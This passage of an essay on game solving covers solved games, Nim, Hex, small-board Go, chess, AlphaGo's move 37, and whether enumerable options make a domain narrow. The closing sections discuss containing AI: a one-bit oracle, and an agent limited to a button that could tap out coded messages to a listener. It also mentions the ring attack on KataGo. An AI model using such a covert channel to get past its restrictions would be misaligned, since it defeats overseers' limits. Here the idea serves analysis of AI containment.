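| Nine men's morris | 1996 | 10^10 | 7.76 × 10^9 | Working backwards |
| Domineering | 2000 | 10^15 | 4.42 × 10^8 | Hand-made patterns |
| Renju (no opening rules) | 2001 | 10^105 | 813,674 | Threat sequences |
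| Awari | 2003 | 10^12 | 8.89 × 10^11 | Working backwards |

The three games in the table with the fewest positions have the three largest solutions, so more positions don't always mean a longer solution. This doesn't show that larger games tend to be easier, because a large game gets into the table only if somebody has found a shortcut. Chess and Go are missing because nobody has found one for either game.

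Size matters much more for strong solutions that list every position, because the computation required depends directly on the number of positions. The record for this method has risen from 9 × 10^11 positions for awari to about 3 × 10^15 for Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which sections of the board rotate. Geoffrey Irving solved Pentago on a Cray supercomputer in 2014. Nobody has strongly solved go-moku, and on these figures nobody will do it by listing positions.

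### Nim and Hex

Some games can be solved without listing their positions. Nim with a hundred heaps of 0 to 999 matches each has 1000^100 = 10^300 positions, about 10^130 times as many as Go, yet the binary rule for Nim still identifies a winning move whenever one exists. The rule uses a single exclusive-or of the heap sizes written in binary, which puts a 1 under every column that contains an odd number of ones.

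| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0101 |
| 9 | 1001 |
| 14 | 1110 |
| Exclusive-or | 0010 |

The exclusive-or is not zero, so the player to move can win. Its only 1 is in the twos column, and the heap of 14 is the only heap with a 1 there. Changing that digit to 0 turns 1110 (14) into 1100 (12) and makes the exclusive-or zero, so the winning move is to take two matches from that heap. The other 27 legal moves all lose to correct play.

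The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap. If the exclusive-or is zero, any move makes it nonzero. A player facing a nonzero value can always restore zero by choosing a heap with a one in the leftmost column that has an odd number of ones, then flipping that heap's digits in every such column. The leftmost digit that changes goes from one to zero, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. An empty table has an exclusive-or of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last match. For a hundred heaps, the calculation combines a hundred ten-digit binary numbers.

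Müller (2023) explains in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* that any position in an impartial game, where both players always have the same moves, is equivalent to some Nim value. Julien Lemoine and Simon Viennot used this to solve Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game of joining dots, from every starting position with up to 44 dots, up from the previous limit of 11.

The space can even be infinite. Allis uses Douglas Hofstadter's MU-puzzle to show how a change of representation can eliminate a search. The question is whether a player can turn the string MI into MU by adding a U after a final I, doubling everything after the M, replacing III with U, or deleting UU. A search might run forever, because the strings can grow without limit. But the number of I's starts at one, and the rules only double it, reduce it by three or leave it alone, so it is never a multiple of three. MU has no I's,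 and zero is a multiple of three, so no player can reach it.

In Hex, we know the result for boards of every size but lack the strategy for most of them. Two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw. John Nash proved around 1950 that the first player wins, with an argument now known as strategy stealing. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if playing second. If the strategy called for a cell the first player already held, the first player could play anywhere else. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win, which contradicts the assumption that the second player had a winning strategy.

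The proof of who wins at Hex is as short for a 1,000 × 1,000 board as for a small one, but it doesn't show the winner which moves to make. Finding a winning strategy gets harder as the board grows. Müller's list of solved boards includes every opening move on the 9 × 9 board by 2012 and the centre opening on the 10 × 10 board in 2013, but nothing beyond that.

### What predicts whether people can solve a game

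In a survey of solved games, van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) considered both the number of positions and the size of the game tree. Dividing each measure into low and high gives four categories.

| | Small game tree | Large game tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Few positions** | Any method can solve it | Only brute force might solve it |
| **Many positions** | Only knowledge of the game might solve it | No method can solve it |

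Brute force here means working through positions in bulk, as in awari. Knowledge-based methods use facts about the particular game to avoid most of the search. The survey concluded that the number of positions matters less than *decision complexity*, roughly the number of decisions a record of the solution must contain. It also found that games take less effort to solve when the first player has a strong initiative, which fits go-moku.

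Heule and Rothkrantz object that the chart poorly explains which games were solved and when. Of the eight solved games they examine, Qubic was solved first, although five of the others have fewer positions and four of those five also have smaller game trees. According to the chart, Awari should have been solvable by any method, because it has relatively few positions and a small game tree. But it was still unsolved when the survey came out, and it was eventually solved only by brute force.

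They propose that what matters is whether known methods can reduce the solution to a manageable size. Four methods had been essential in the past, and each suits a particular kind of game:

- Working backwards suits games that lose pieces as they go on, so that the late positions form a small set.
- Storing results for reuse suits games in which many different orders of moves lead to the same position.
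- Threat sequences suit games that a player can win suddenly, such as go-moku.
- Pattern rules suit games in which a small part of the board can decide the result.

This explains the record better than the chart does. It is less useful for prediction, because Heule and Rothkrantz rated each method's usefulness for games whose solutions they already knew. They also admit that finding out which methods apply to a new game takes time and effort. They expected checkers and 15 × 15 Hex to be solved within the decade. Checkers was solved in 2007, but Hex had been solved only up to 10 × 10 by the time of Müller's survey.

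The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, because solution size is a variant of decision complexity in which one stored rule can cover many decisions, and neither side thinks the number of positions is the main factor. A game's popularity also affects when it is solved. Heule and Rothkrantz suggest that the pentomino game, which elementary methods were enough to solve, went unsolved until 1996 because few people cared about it.

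### The record since then

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw. Allis had estimated that the game has about 10^18 positions. Captures remove pieces, so Schaeffer's team could build databases of every position with up to ten pieces and search forwards from the start until they reached positions in the databases. Captures are also compulsory, which leaves an average of only about three legal moves per turn.

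Othello has about 10^28 positions, and its board fills up instead of emptying, so nobody can build endgame databases in the same way. In 1994 Allis thought nobody would solve it in the coming decades without discovering new structure in the game. Müller reports that Hiroki Takizawa weakly solved it in 2023 without such a discovery. Takizawa identified 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares that would together prove a draw, and searched from them to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. A strong existing program then solved those on three supercomputers. The computation examined about 10^18 positions, roughly one in every 10^10.

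James Allen and Allis each solved Connect Four in 1988. In 2025, Markus Böck produced a complete look-up table that gives the result of all of the standard board's positions, about 4.5 trillion. The table takes up only 89.6 gigabytes, less than a fifth of a bit per position, because large groups of positions share the same structure and the table stores that structure only once.

Small Go boards are the best evidence that a small game can be hard to solve. Most earlier solutions used a simplified rule about repetition. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) instead uses positional superko, the common rule against recreating any earlier whole-board position. Legal moves then depend on the game's history, so a full state consists of the stones, the player to move and the set of earlier boards.

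One of the most useful methods in game solving is to store the result for each position and look it up when another order of moves leads there. Superko, the rule against recreating an earlier board, makes these stored results unreliable, because a move that wins in one game may be illegal in another that has reached the same position. Kharma and Schintke proved that a stored win is still valid if none of the boards the winner has to create has already occurred and two further conditions hold. A solver can ignore most repetitions by the loser, because forbidding them only reduces the loser's options. On the 3 × 7 board, their program needed 112 million search steps with this theorem and 664 billion without it.

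The table compares some of their boards. The arrangements column counts illegal positions too, so it gives an upper limit on the number of legal ones. Where the program needed a separate proof for each player, the table shows the longer one.

| Board | Arrangements | Search steps in the longest proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 531,441 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 × 18 | 3.9 × 10^8 | 7.7 trillion |
| 4 × 5 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 42 million |
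| 5 × 5 | 8.5 × 10^11 | 2.0 billion |
| 5 × 6 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 1.2 trillion |
| 6 × 6 | 1.5 × 10^17 | at least about 10^14 (extrapolated) |

Solving Go on a single row of 18 points took more steps than solving it on the 5 × 6 board, which has about 500,000 times as many arrangements. Play on one row consists largely of captures and recaptures, so nearly every result depends on the earlier moves and the program can rarely reuse it. In the longest 1 × 12 proof, the program expanded 163,000 distinct nodes more than 9,000 times each on average. The one-row searches also ran without a pruning technique that the program used on most other boards, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

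The repetition rule can change the result as well as the difficulty. Under the simplified rules, Black captures everything on the 4 × 7 board and wins by 28 points. Under superko, Black wins by only 12, because the rule forbids a recapture that Black needs.

The 6 × 6 Go board has at most 3^36 ≈ 1.5 × 10^17 arrangements, fewer than Allis's estimate for checkers and far fewer than the number of positions in Othello. It was still unsolved in October 2026. Kharma and Schintke consider it out of reach without a qualitative advance, although they extrapolate that solving it would take about 50 days on one of their machines. That is a manageable amount of computing, but the figure is a minimum, and the effort grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board.

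Under superko, 6 × 6 Go is much larger than its number of board arrangements suggests, because a full state includes the set of earlier boards, and there are vastly more such sets than boards. But history alone does not explain why the game was hard to solve. When Müller listed it as an open challenge in 2023, nobody had solved it under any rules, including simplified ones where history hardly matters. Counting history also does not help the size criterion explain why go-moku was solved, since the order of earlier moves is irrelevant there and the positions still outnumber those of chess by some 60 orders of magnitude.

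### The prospects for chess

The shape of a space may matter as well as its size. Atashpendar and colleagues inferred the pockets in the space of chess from the shortest legal routes they could find between pairs of positions. The positions came from random play and from about two million human games, and fell between the 5th and 50th moves, counting each player's moves separately. After removing pairs that obviously could not connect, they found a route for 79 per cent of the random pairs and 85 per cent of the human ones.

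Routes between random positions clustered around lengths of 20 and 45 moves. The researchers think the shorter routes stay within one pocket of the space and the longer ones cross between pockets. Routes between positions from human games were mostly about 18 moves long. Pawns probably create the pockets, because they cannot move backwards and players tend to keep the same pawn structure for a long time. Positions from games with different openings were indeed further apart.

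The researchers conclude that connections matter as much as size in making chess complex. Their data show that chess has this kind of structure, but they did not compare games to see whether this structure makes a game harder to solve or play. Irreversible moves can help a solver, as captures do in checkers. The researchers also found that skilled players follow very few branches. In the middle of the game, players chose an average of only slightly more than one continuation per position.

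Elon Musk similarly wrote on X on 3 September 2026 that very few chess moves are "not utterly stupid" and that people would fully solve the game one day. He was replying to a post about how fast chess branches. *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X* (Gomez, 2026) reports that Musk then compared chess to checkers. The website Chess.com replied that possible chess games outnumber the atoms in the observable universe by about 40 orders of magnitude, and that a solution would have to map all of them. Musk countered that legal positions are about 40 orders of magnitude fewer than the atoms.

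Given the usual estimate of 10^80 atoms, both figures are roughly right, though the number of positions is closer to 35 orders of magnitude below the number of atoms. As Gomez points out, the two sides were counting different things. But Chess.com was wrong about what a solution requires, since Takizawa solved Othello without mapping all of its around 10^58 possible games.

Musk's point about stupid moves is true of good play, but a solver can ignore such moves for only one side. A proof needs only one move in each position for the side whose result it guarantees, which is why Allis could consider just ten candidates for Black. It has to cover every move by the other side, including the absurd ones. According to Müller, the main problem with using game-playing neural networks for solving is that they evaluate positions slowly, and a solver has to deal with a massive number of extremely unlikely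 positions that a player can ignore. If chess is a draw, as most people expect, a weak solution needs a proof of this kind for each player.

Musk also argued that superintelligent AI would solve and compress chess in ways far beyond our understanding, according to *国际象棋网站实习生在线霸凌马斯克，百万网友围观*, an article by 瓦砾村夫 (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng. The hardness theorems for generalised chess do not rule this out, but the shortcuts that worked in other games look weak in chess. Heule and Rothkrantz estimate that winning threat sequences become available within about ten turns in go-moku but only well after twenty in chess.

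Working backwards from endgames is also still far from solving chess, which starts with 32 pieces. In 2024 Musk predicted that chess would be essentially solved within ten years. Emil Sutovsky, chief executive of the international chess federation FIDE, replied that computers could not yet solve all positions with nine pieces, as Odisha TV reported.

The number of positions barely helps to decide which predictions about solving chess are right. The go-moku searches created about 10^6.7 nodes in a space of 10^105, so the exponent for the search was about 6 per cent of the exponent for the space. The same ratio of exponents would give fewer than a thousand nodes for chess, which is absurd. Othello's ratio would give about 10^29 positions, and awari's would give all 4.8 × 10^44.

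## Move 37 and the list of legal moves

Nobody has solved Go on the full board, so strong programs can still find moves that no human expects. The most famous is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. It is the best counterexample to the size criterion, because anyone who knew the rules could have listed it among the legal moves before AlphaGo played it, even though people often describe it as a move nobody could have foreseen.

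### What happened in game two

The game took place in Seoul on 10 March 2016, the day after AlphaGo had won the first of the five games. Lee placed his 18th stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo, playing Black, replied one point further in and one point down, on the fifth line. Go players call this a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. The usual target is a stone on the third line. A shoulder hit against a stone on the fourth line lets the opponent take a wider strip of territory along the side, and most players thought that gave away too much.

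One English-language commentator thought the move was a mistake, and Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost five formal games to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers. He also found the move odd, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with Black's 18 other stones. Lee resigned after 211 moves. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) quotes him as saying he never felt he was leading.

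It is less clear how much move 37 contributed to the win. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, treated it as the last piece of a plan. AlphaGo's move 15 was a threat that professionals usually make much later, and only after extending along the bottom of the board. AlphaGo added a stone nearby at move 29, and move 37 made the combination work, eventually giving Black ten points of territory there. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, however, cites an expert commentary on which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37, and concludes that the move was a psychological blow but did not win the game. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange. So move 37 was probably a good move, though perhaps not the best one at that moment.

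### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest description of AlphaGo. It covers the version that beat Fan Hui. The version that played Lee worked in much the same way, but had larger networks and learned to judge positions from a different set of games.

The program had three main parts. A *policy network* took a board position and gave every legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained it to predict the human's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server, so it was a model of human play. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human's move 57 per cent of the time. A *value network* took a position and returned a single number, its estimate of who would win. The third part was a tree search that used both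 networks.

The search ran a large number of simulated lines of play from the current position. At each position in the tree, it followed the move *a* with the highest value of Q(a) + u(a). Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have already gone through that move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

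u(a) = c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here P(a) is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of simulations through the position, n(a) is the number of those that took this move, and *c* is a constant, which was 5 in the version that played Fan Hui. When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, the program evaluated the position with the value network and also played the game out to the end with a fast, crude policy. It averaged the two results and used the average to update Q for every move along the line. When time ran out, it played the move that the most simulations had taken.

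The formula explains how the program could play a move that its model of human play considered very unlikely. Suppose that P(a) is 1 in 10,000 and no simulation has tried the move. After 10,000 simulations its bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05, which may not be enough to get it tried. After a million, the bonus is 0.5. By then, a popular move with a probability of 30 per cent and half a million visits has a bonus of only 0.003. Sooner or later the search tries the unlikely move, and from then on its results count for more and more and the opinion of the policy network for less and less. The version in Seoul examined about 60,000 positions per second. If each simulation counts as one position, a million of them would take about 17 seconds. (These numbers only illustrate the formula. They leave out some adjustments that the program made, and they are not a record of its search at move 37.)

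Two design choices probably helped AlphaGo with unusual moves. First, a model of human play guided its search. Another policy network played better than this model, because it had trained on games against earlier versions of itself, but AlphaGo as a whole did better with the human model. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best one. Second, in the version that played Fan Hui, every position used to train the value network came immediately after a move drawn at random from the legal ones, so that network trained on millions of positions that sensible play would not have produced.

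None of this made AlphaGo's moves easy to predict, even for its developers. One of them said the team had no idea which moves it would come up with. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that two copies of AlphaGo trained separately on the same human games might not both have played the move, because training involved random choices at several stages. But the search tree had a branch for every legal move in each position it expanded, and the program could play only a move on one of those branches.

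### How surprising the move was

In an account that Google published after the last game, DeepMind put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. A player choosing at random from the legal moves would have had a 1 in 326 chance of playing it. The board has 361 points, and the game record shows no captures in the first 36 moves, so 325 points were open. All of them were legal for Black, and AlphaGo could also pass.

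A standard measure of an event's surprise, in bits, is log₂(1/p), where *p* is the probability the observer gave it beforehand. If a move were chosen at random from the 325 open points, each point would have a probability of 1/325, and any choice would carry 8.3 bits of surprise. Under the model of human play, the move had a probability of 1 in 10,000, about 31 times lower than under a random choice. That is 13.3 bits of surprise, about as much as 13 heads in a row from a fair coin.

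A good model normally puts most of its probability on a few moves, which leaves almost every other move below the average of 1/325. Suppose that 25 moves shared 99 per cent of the probability. The other 300 would share 1 per cent, an average of 1 in 30,000 each. A move at 1 in 10,000 would then be three times as likely as the average move in that group, and much more likely than a stone in an empty corner.

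Moves that a human would each play with a probability of 1 in 10,000 need not be rare as a group. If a hundred of the legal moves in a typical position each had that probability, a human would play one of them about once in a hundred turns, or about once per game, since a player has roughly a hundred turns in a game like this one.

Lee played such a move himself three days later, in game four. Playing White, he placed move 78 between two black stones near the centre. Google's account gives this move the same 1 in 10,000 chance. The game record again shows no earlier captures, so 284 points were open, and choosing one at random would have produced this move 35 times as often as the model of human play predicted. AlphaGo replied badly while estimating its chance of winning at 70 per cent. Eight moves later, that estimate fell sharply. AlphaGo captured the stone at move 91 but eventually resigned.

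Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes the two moves as equally unlikely and inventive. One came from the program that won the match 4–1, and the other from the human who lost it. A low probability under a model of human play therefore doesn't show superhuman ability. A beginner's blunder would also have a low probability. The probability depends on the model used to predict the move. Somebody who consulted KataGo in 2019 would have found move 37 much less strange than the commentators did in 2016, although the number of possible Go positions had not changed.

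### An upper limit on surprise

A forecaster with a complete list of legal moves can limit how surprising any move will be. If the forecaster gives half the weight to the model of human play and half to a blind draw from the 325 open points, every point has a probability of at least 1/650, so no stone AlphaGo could place would carry more than about 9.3 bits of surprise. This mixture gives every move at least half the probability the model alone would give it, so it adds at most one bit of surprise.

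The guarantee holds against an opponent of any strength, and the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about good play. But the list of actions must be complete. An action missing from the list has a probability of zero, so the formula makes the surprise infinite if it occurs. Assigning some probability to a "something else" category keeps the surprise finite, but the forecaster still doesn't know what to expect.

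The limit also depends very little on the size of the game. Doubling the number of legal moves raises it by one bit, and the total number of positions does not affect it.

### The counterexample as an argument

These facts suggest the following argument against the size criterion.

1. Go has a vast state space, with about 2 × 10^170 legal arrangements of stones.
2. In every position, a short procedure lists all the legal moves and the position that each leads to.
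3. So no player, however strong, can make a move in Go that we could not have listed beforehand.
4. A domain is rich only if a stronger agent could take actions there that we could not have listed beforehand.
5. So Go is vast but not rich, and vast size does not make a domain rich.

The first two premises follow from the rules. To list the legal moves, the procedure goes through the 361 points and crosses out occupied points, points where a new stone's group would have no empty point next to it after any captures, and points where a new stone would recreate an earlier board position. The remaining points, plus the option to pass, are the legal moves. The moves in Go are therefore *enumerable options*, meaning that a known procedure can list them in full, even though nobody could examine all their consequences.

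The third step would follow even if AlphaGo had played only dull moves. Move 37 matters because it is where we would most expect the claim to fail. If a superhuman player could go beyond our list of legal moves, we might expect it to do so with a move that baffles the experts. Move 37 baffled them, but it was a stone on an open point and was already on the list.

Premise 4 is the most open to dispute, because Yudkowsky's definition of a rich domain mentions neither lists nor actions. The definition depends on whether we can find the best strategies and whether we can rule outcomes out. A defender of the size criterion could reject premise 4 and say that nobody foresaw AlphaGo's choice, which is enough to make Go rich. Even then, the first three steps show that a domain can be as large as Go without containing any action we don't know about. Whether that makes Go narrow depends on which failures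 of foresight matter.

### Four ways to be caught out

The claim that nobody foresaw move 37 could mean that observers did not know the option existed, that they knew it existed but did not expect the player to choose it, that they did not understand why it worked, or that they did not know what it could lead to. The table compares the move with Arbital's example of eleventh-century people who see a sketch of an air conditioner.

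| What the observer may fail to foresee | Move 37 | The air conditioner |
|---|---|---|
| That the option exists | Foreseen, as one of 325 open points | Not foreseen |
| That the agent will choose it | Not foreseen | Not foreseen |
| Why it works | Not foreseen | Not foreseen |
| What it can lead to | Foreseen, as further legal positions and then a result | Not foreseen |

The failure to predict AlphaGo's choice is an ordinary case of Vingean unpredictability. People also failed to understand the move, but only briefly. Fan Hui saw its connection with the other stones after about ten seconds, and Kierulf published an explanation the same day. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that by April 2017 players of all levels were trying new moves and re-evaluating inherited ideas because of AlphaGo's games.

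The last row needs some care, because people watching knew the possible results of move 37 but not which would happen. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was high from about the middle of the game, when professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. Everyone knew that more stones would follow, some might be captured, and one player would win. A draw on points was impossible because White received 7.5 points for moving second. Nobody had to add a new possible result afterwards.

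Observers also had a name for the move as soon as they saw it, and even a commentator who called it bad had already understood what kind of move it was. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum discussion from the time of the match, a player who had tuned in late described it as "a shoulder hit on a 4th line stone". *What was so great about move 37* notes that it resembles a common shape, but further from the edge than usual.

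### Unawareness

Economists have studied the failure in the first row of the table as *unawareness*. Someone who is uncertain about an event has considered it but doesn't know whether it will happen, as when a traveller wonders whether a flight will be late. Someone who is unaware of an event has never thought of it, as a traveller in 1850 had never thought of flights, and so cannot give it a probability or plan for it.

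Unawareness turns out to be surprisingly hard to represent in the usual models of knowledge, which start with a list of every possible state of the world. In 1998, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that such models leave no room for it, given three plausible conditions:

- If you are unaware of something, you do not know it, and you do not know that you do not know it.
- You never know that you are unaware of a particular thing.
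- If you are unaware of something, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.

To prove this, suppose you are unaware of some event E, and call the fact that you are unaware of it F. By the third condition you are unaware of F, so by the first you do not know that you do not know F. But by the second condition you never know F, whatever the state of the world. "You do not know F" is therefore true in every state on the list, and the usual models assume that people know whatever is true in every state. So you do know that you do not know F, which is a contradiction, and nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything.

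Economists usually treat this result as a defect of the models, because real people are unaware of many things. To fix it, Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper proposed a model in 2006 in which people reason with different lists of states, and someone who lacks a concept has a poorer list. But the original model is about right for Go, because the rules supply the list of states and both players know the rules. The proof works for a list of any length, including the 5,478 positions of tic-tac-toe and the 10^170 of Go, so adding states to a list that everyone shares doesn't create unawareness.

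Real players don't keep the whole list of legal moves in mind, as a defender of the size criterion might object. Most professionals would never have considered the fifth-line shoulder hit in that position, and in everyday language we could say they were unaware of it. But this is a failure of attention, which going through the list would correct. Anyone who checked the 325 open points one by one would have come to the point AlphaGo chose and known at once that a stone could go there. No list available in the eleventh century would have made anyone aware of the air conditioner, because nobody had the concepts needed to write the entry.

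An observer who has a probability for every legal move can respond to move 37 by ordinary updating. They raise their estimate of how well Black is doing, and perhaps of how often AlphaGo plays on the fifth line. But an observer who discovers a new kind of action must first add it to the list and then decide how much probability to move to it, because the old probabilities don't determine that amount.

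### A queen move in chess

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero provides a similar case in chess. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules of chess, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. In one of its games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, a pawn attacked AlphaZero's queen, which was close to the black king. Most players would look for a square from which the queen could keep up the pressure. On move 26, AlphaZero moved it to h1, the corner square next to its own king, and went on to win. The move was one of 48 legal moves White had in that position.

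The example adds little to the argument, because the list of legal moves was much shorter than in Go and there is no published estimate of how likely a human was to play the move. It does remove one possible doubt about AlphaGo, which had learned from human games and might therefore have stayed close to what humans knew. AlphaZero learned without human games, and it could still choose only from the list of legal moves.

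The program's designers wrote down a list of moves before training began, and it was longer than the list of legal ones. For chess, the network's output has 4,672 entries, one for each of 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares, and the program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero. Training could change the probabilities but could not add an entry.

### Counting strategies instead of moves

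Perhaps legal moves are the wrong things to list, since a game is a contest between strategies and a single move may mean little outside the plan it belongs to. Kierulf's account of game two supports this objection, because he admired how moves 15, 29 and 37 worked together. There were 347 open points at move 15, 333 at move 29 and 325 at move 37, which makes about 37.6 million combinations of three points. A computer could print that list, though nobody would read it, but a list of the complete strategies for Go would be too long to print.

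If a defender of the size criterion concedes that Go has few moves but calls it rich because it has so many strategies, then tic-tac-toe is rich as well. There are 9 × 8 = 72 tic-tac-toe positions in which each player has made one mark, and cross has seven possible moves in each. A strategy specifies one of the seven for every position, so there are 7^72, or about 7 × 10^60, ways to fill in this part of the strategy alone. That is more than 10^16 times the number of legal positions in chess. The number of complete strategies for cross has 1,245 digits and is far greater than the number of positions in Go.

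Some of this excess comes from counting replies in positions that the strategy would never allow. The defender might want to leave those out, but the number would still be enormous. Cross has nine opening moves, then a choice of seven after each of nought's eight replies, then a choice of five after each of the 48 ways the game can have gone by then. If the choices may depend on the order of the earlier moves, that makes 9 × 7^8 × 5^48, or about 1.8 × 10^41, plans for cross's first three moves.

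The defender could also count only the strategies worth considering. That would give a sensible number for tic-tac-toe, but deciding which strategies qualify takes knowledge of how to play well. We have that knowledge for tic-tac-toe but only part of it for Go, so the count for Go would depend on how much we had learned.

The objection is right that a plan can be new even when all its moves are familiar. The ring attack on KataGo, for example, consisted entirely of legal moves. A list of moves doesn't help anyone anticipate such a plan. Neither does the number of possible plans, because that number is astronomical even in a game that children master.

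## Why a finite list of options is not enough either

If we replaced the size criterion with a test of whether a domain's options can be listed, a chatbot's domain would count as narrow. The test extends the argument from move 37. If Go is narrow because anyone can list its legal moves, perhaps any domain whose options can be listed is narrow, however many positions they lead to. This test would be convenient for people who design restricted AI systems, because they can usually list everything a system can output.

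### Text and buttons

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible replies of exactly 100 tokens. A short program could print them all, given enough time. So the replies are enumerable options in the same sense as the moves in Go.

The procedure that lists the moves in Go also gives the position each one leads to. For a chatbot's replies, the same kind of procedure gives only the text on the reader's screen. The text can have serious effects, since changing "is" to "isn't" in "this mushroom is poisonous" could kill somebody. But whether the reader laughs, sends money or runs a program in the reply depends on the reader, and we know of no rule that predicts it.

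A much shorter list has the same problem, although a defender of the size criterion might cite this example as support because 10^470 is far larger than the number of positions in Go. An unlabelled button on a wall offers only two options, pressing it or leaving it alone. It may be connected to nothing, to a doorbell or to the sprinklers in a museum's archive, and someone who can see only the button doesn't know how bad the result could be.

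The button is rich under the definition that joins the two conditions with "or", because we cannot bound what will happen. This is less clear under Yudkowsky's version, which joins them with "and", since nobody needs help to search two options. The answer then depends on how much of the system at the other end of the wire we count as part of the domain. What the agent knows also matters. An agent as ignorant as we are might cause an accident but can't use the button cleverly, whereas one that has worked out the wiring may have a strategy that we would not recognise.

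Even a list of two options allows a vast number of sequences if the agent can choose from it repeatedly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token reply carries 100 × log₂(50,000), or about 1,561 bits. An agent that can either press the button or not once a second has as many possible sequences after about 26 minutes as there are 100-token replies. It could tap out any of those replies in code to a listener.

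Yudkowsky also considered an AI that outputs a single bit. In an unfinished dialogue about question-answering systems, one speaker proposes asking an AI only which of two policies would better deal with the dangers of AI, and the other replies that nobody could trust the answer. The restriction helps, because the AI can only influence which of two policies people choose, and they have already read both. But any limit on the damage comes from what people know about those policies, and having only two possible answers would be far less reassuring if they had not read them.

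A domain can also be narrow even if nobody could list its options. Someone can throw a ball in infinitely many directions. But if it leaves the hand at 20 metres per second in still air, it cannot rise more than about 20 metres above the hand, whatever its direction. A ball with starting speed *v* has only enough energy to rise at most v²/2g, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

### Bounds that hold against any player

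Go is narrow for the same reason the ball's height is. We know the rules that determine what each move can do, and we can use them to prove that some results are impossible. Such a proof is an *outcome bound*, and it meets the challenge in the second part of Yudkowsky's definition.

Under Chinese rules, for example, Go players score for the points their stones occupy and the empty points they surround. Each of the 361 points counts for at most one player, so Black's margin must lie between −361 and +361, before White's compensation for moving second. This bound holds whatever strategies the players use, but it depends on the exact rules. Under Japanese rules, players also score for captured stones, and they can refill the points where stones were captured, so in principle the margin can exceed 361.

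A chess bishop always stays on squares of one colour. Each diagonal step changes its row number and column number by one, so no move changes whether their sum is odd or even, and the bishop can never reach 32 of the 64 squares.

A king and a single bishop can never checkmate a lone king either. To give check, the bishop must stand on the same colour as the enemy king. The squares directly beside, above and below that king are all of the other colour, so the bishop attacks none of them and the attacking king would have to guard them all. But to guard both a square beside the enemy king and one above or below it, the attacking king would have to stand on a square touching the enemy king, which the rules forbid.

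Endgame tables provide bounds through computation. If a table lists a five-piece position as a draw, a defender who follows the table cannot lose, even to an opponent who is far stronger than any existing program. This bound is weaker than the one for the lone bishop because it holds only if the defender plays the right moves, whereas a lone bishop cannot mate even a defender who is trying to lose.

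Even a weak player can know such bounds. In Arbital's example, a novice facing a powerful chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. For the novice, the program is uncontainable in its play but containable in its physical actions.

### Dreyfus on large domains and open ones

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of early AI research, distinguished the size of a domain from its openness long before any program could beat a chess champion. In 1972 he divided intelligent activities into four areas. The table combines his examples with some from his 1965 version.

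| Area | What defines it | A game | Another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter | Naming a country that starts with the last letter of the previous one | Translating word by word with a dictionary |
| Simple-formal | The rules are complete and we can calculate everything | Nim, tic-tac-toe | Proving theorems in decidable mathematics |
| Complex-formal | The rules are complete but exhaustive calculation is impossible | Chess, Go | Proving theorems in undecidable mathematics |
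| Nonformal | Behaviour is orderly but does not follow complete rules | Riddles | Understanding everyday language |

The complex-formal area differs from the simple-formal area mainly in size. Games like chess and Go have so many possible lines of play that programs must rely on rules of thumb. Dreyfus thought the nonformal area was entirely different in kind, and he objected to numbering the areas because that made the fourth, nonformal area seem merely more complex than the third.

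His example from 1965 was betting on horses. A bettor can usually get by with a horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. In chess, a finite number of concepts determines every possible combination, whereas nobody can list even the kinds of fact that might matter at the racetrack. Here too, the list of options is complete, since the bettor chooses from a few runners, but it doesn't limit what can affect the result.

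Dreyfus used his classification to predict the limits of computers, and he was wrong. He expected programs to struggle in the complex-formal area, and thought that digital techniques could not directly reproduce adult behaviour in the nonformal area. Programs now beat every human at chess and Go, and they converse fluently on almost any subject. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had ridiculed arguments of this kind in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, including the idea that a computer is "barred by its finite number of states" from activities people consider uniquely human.

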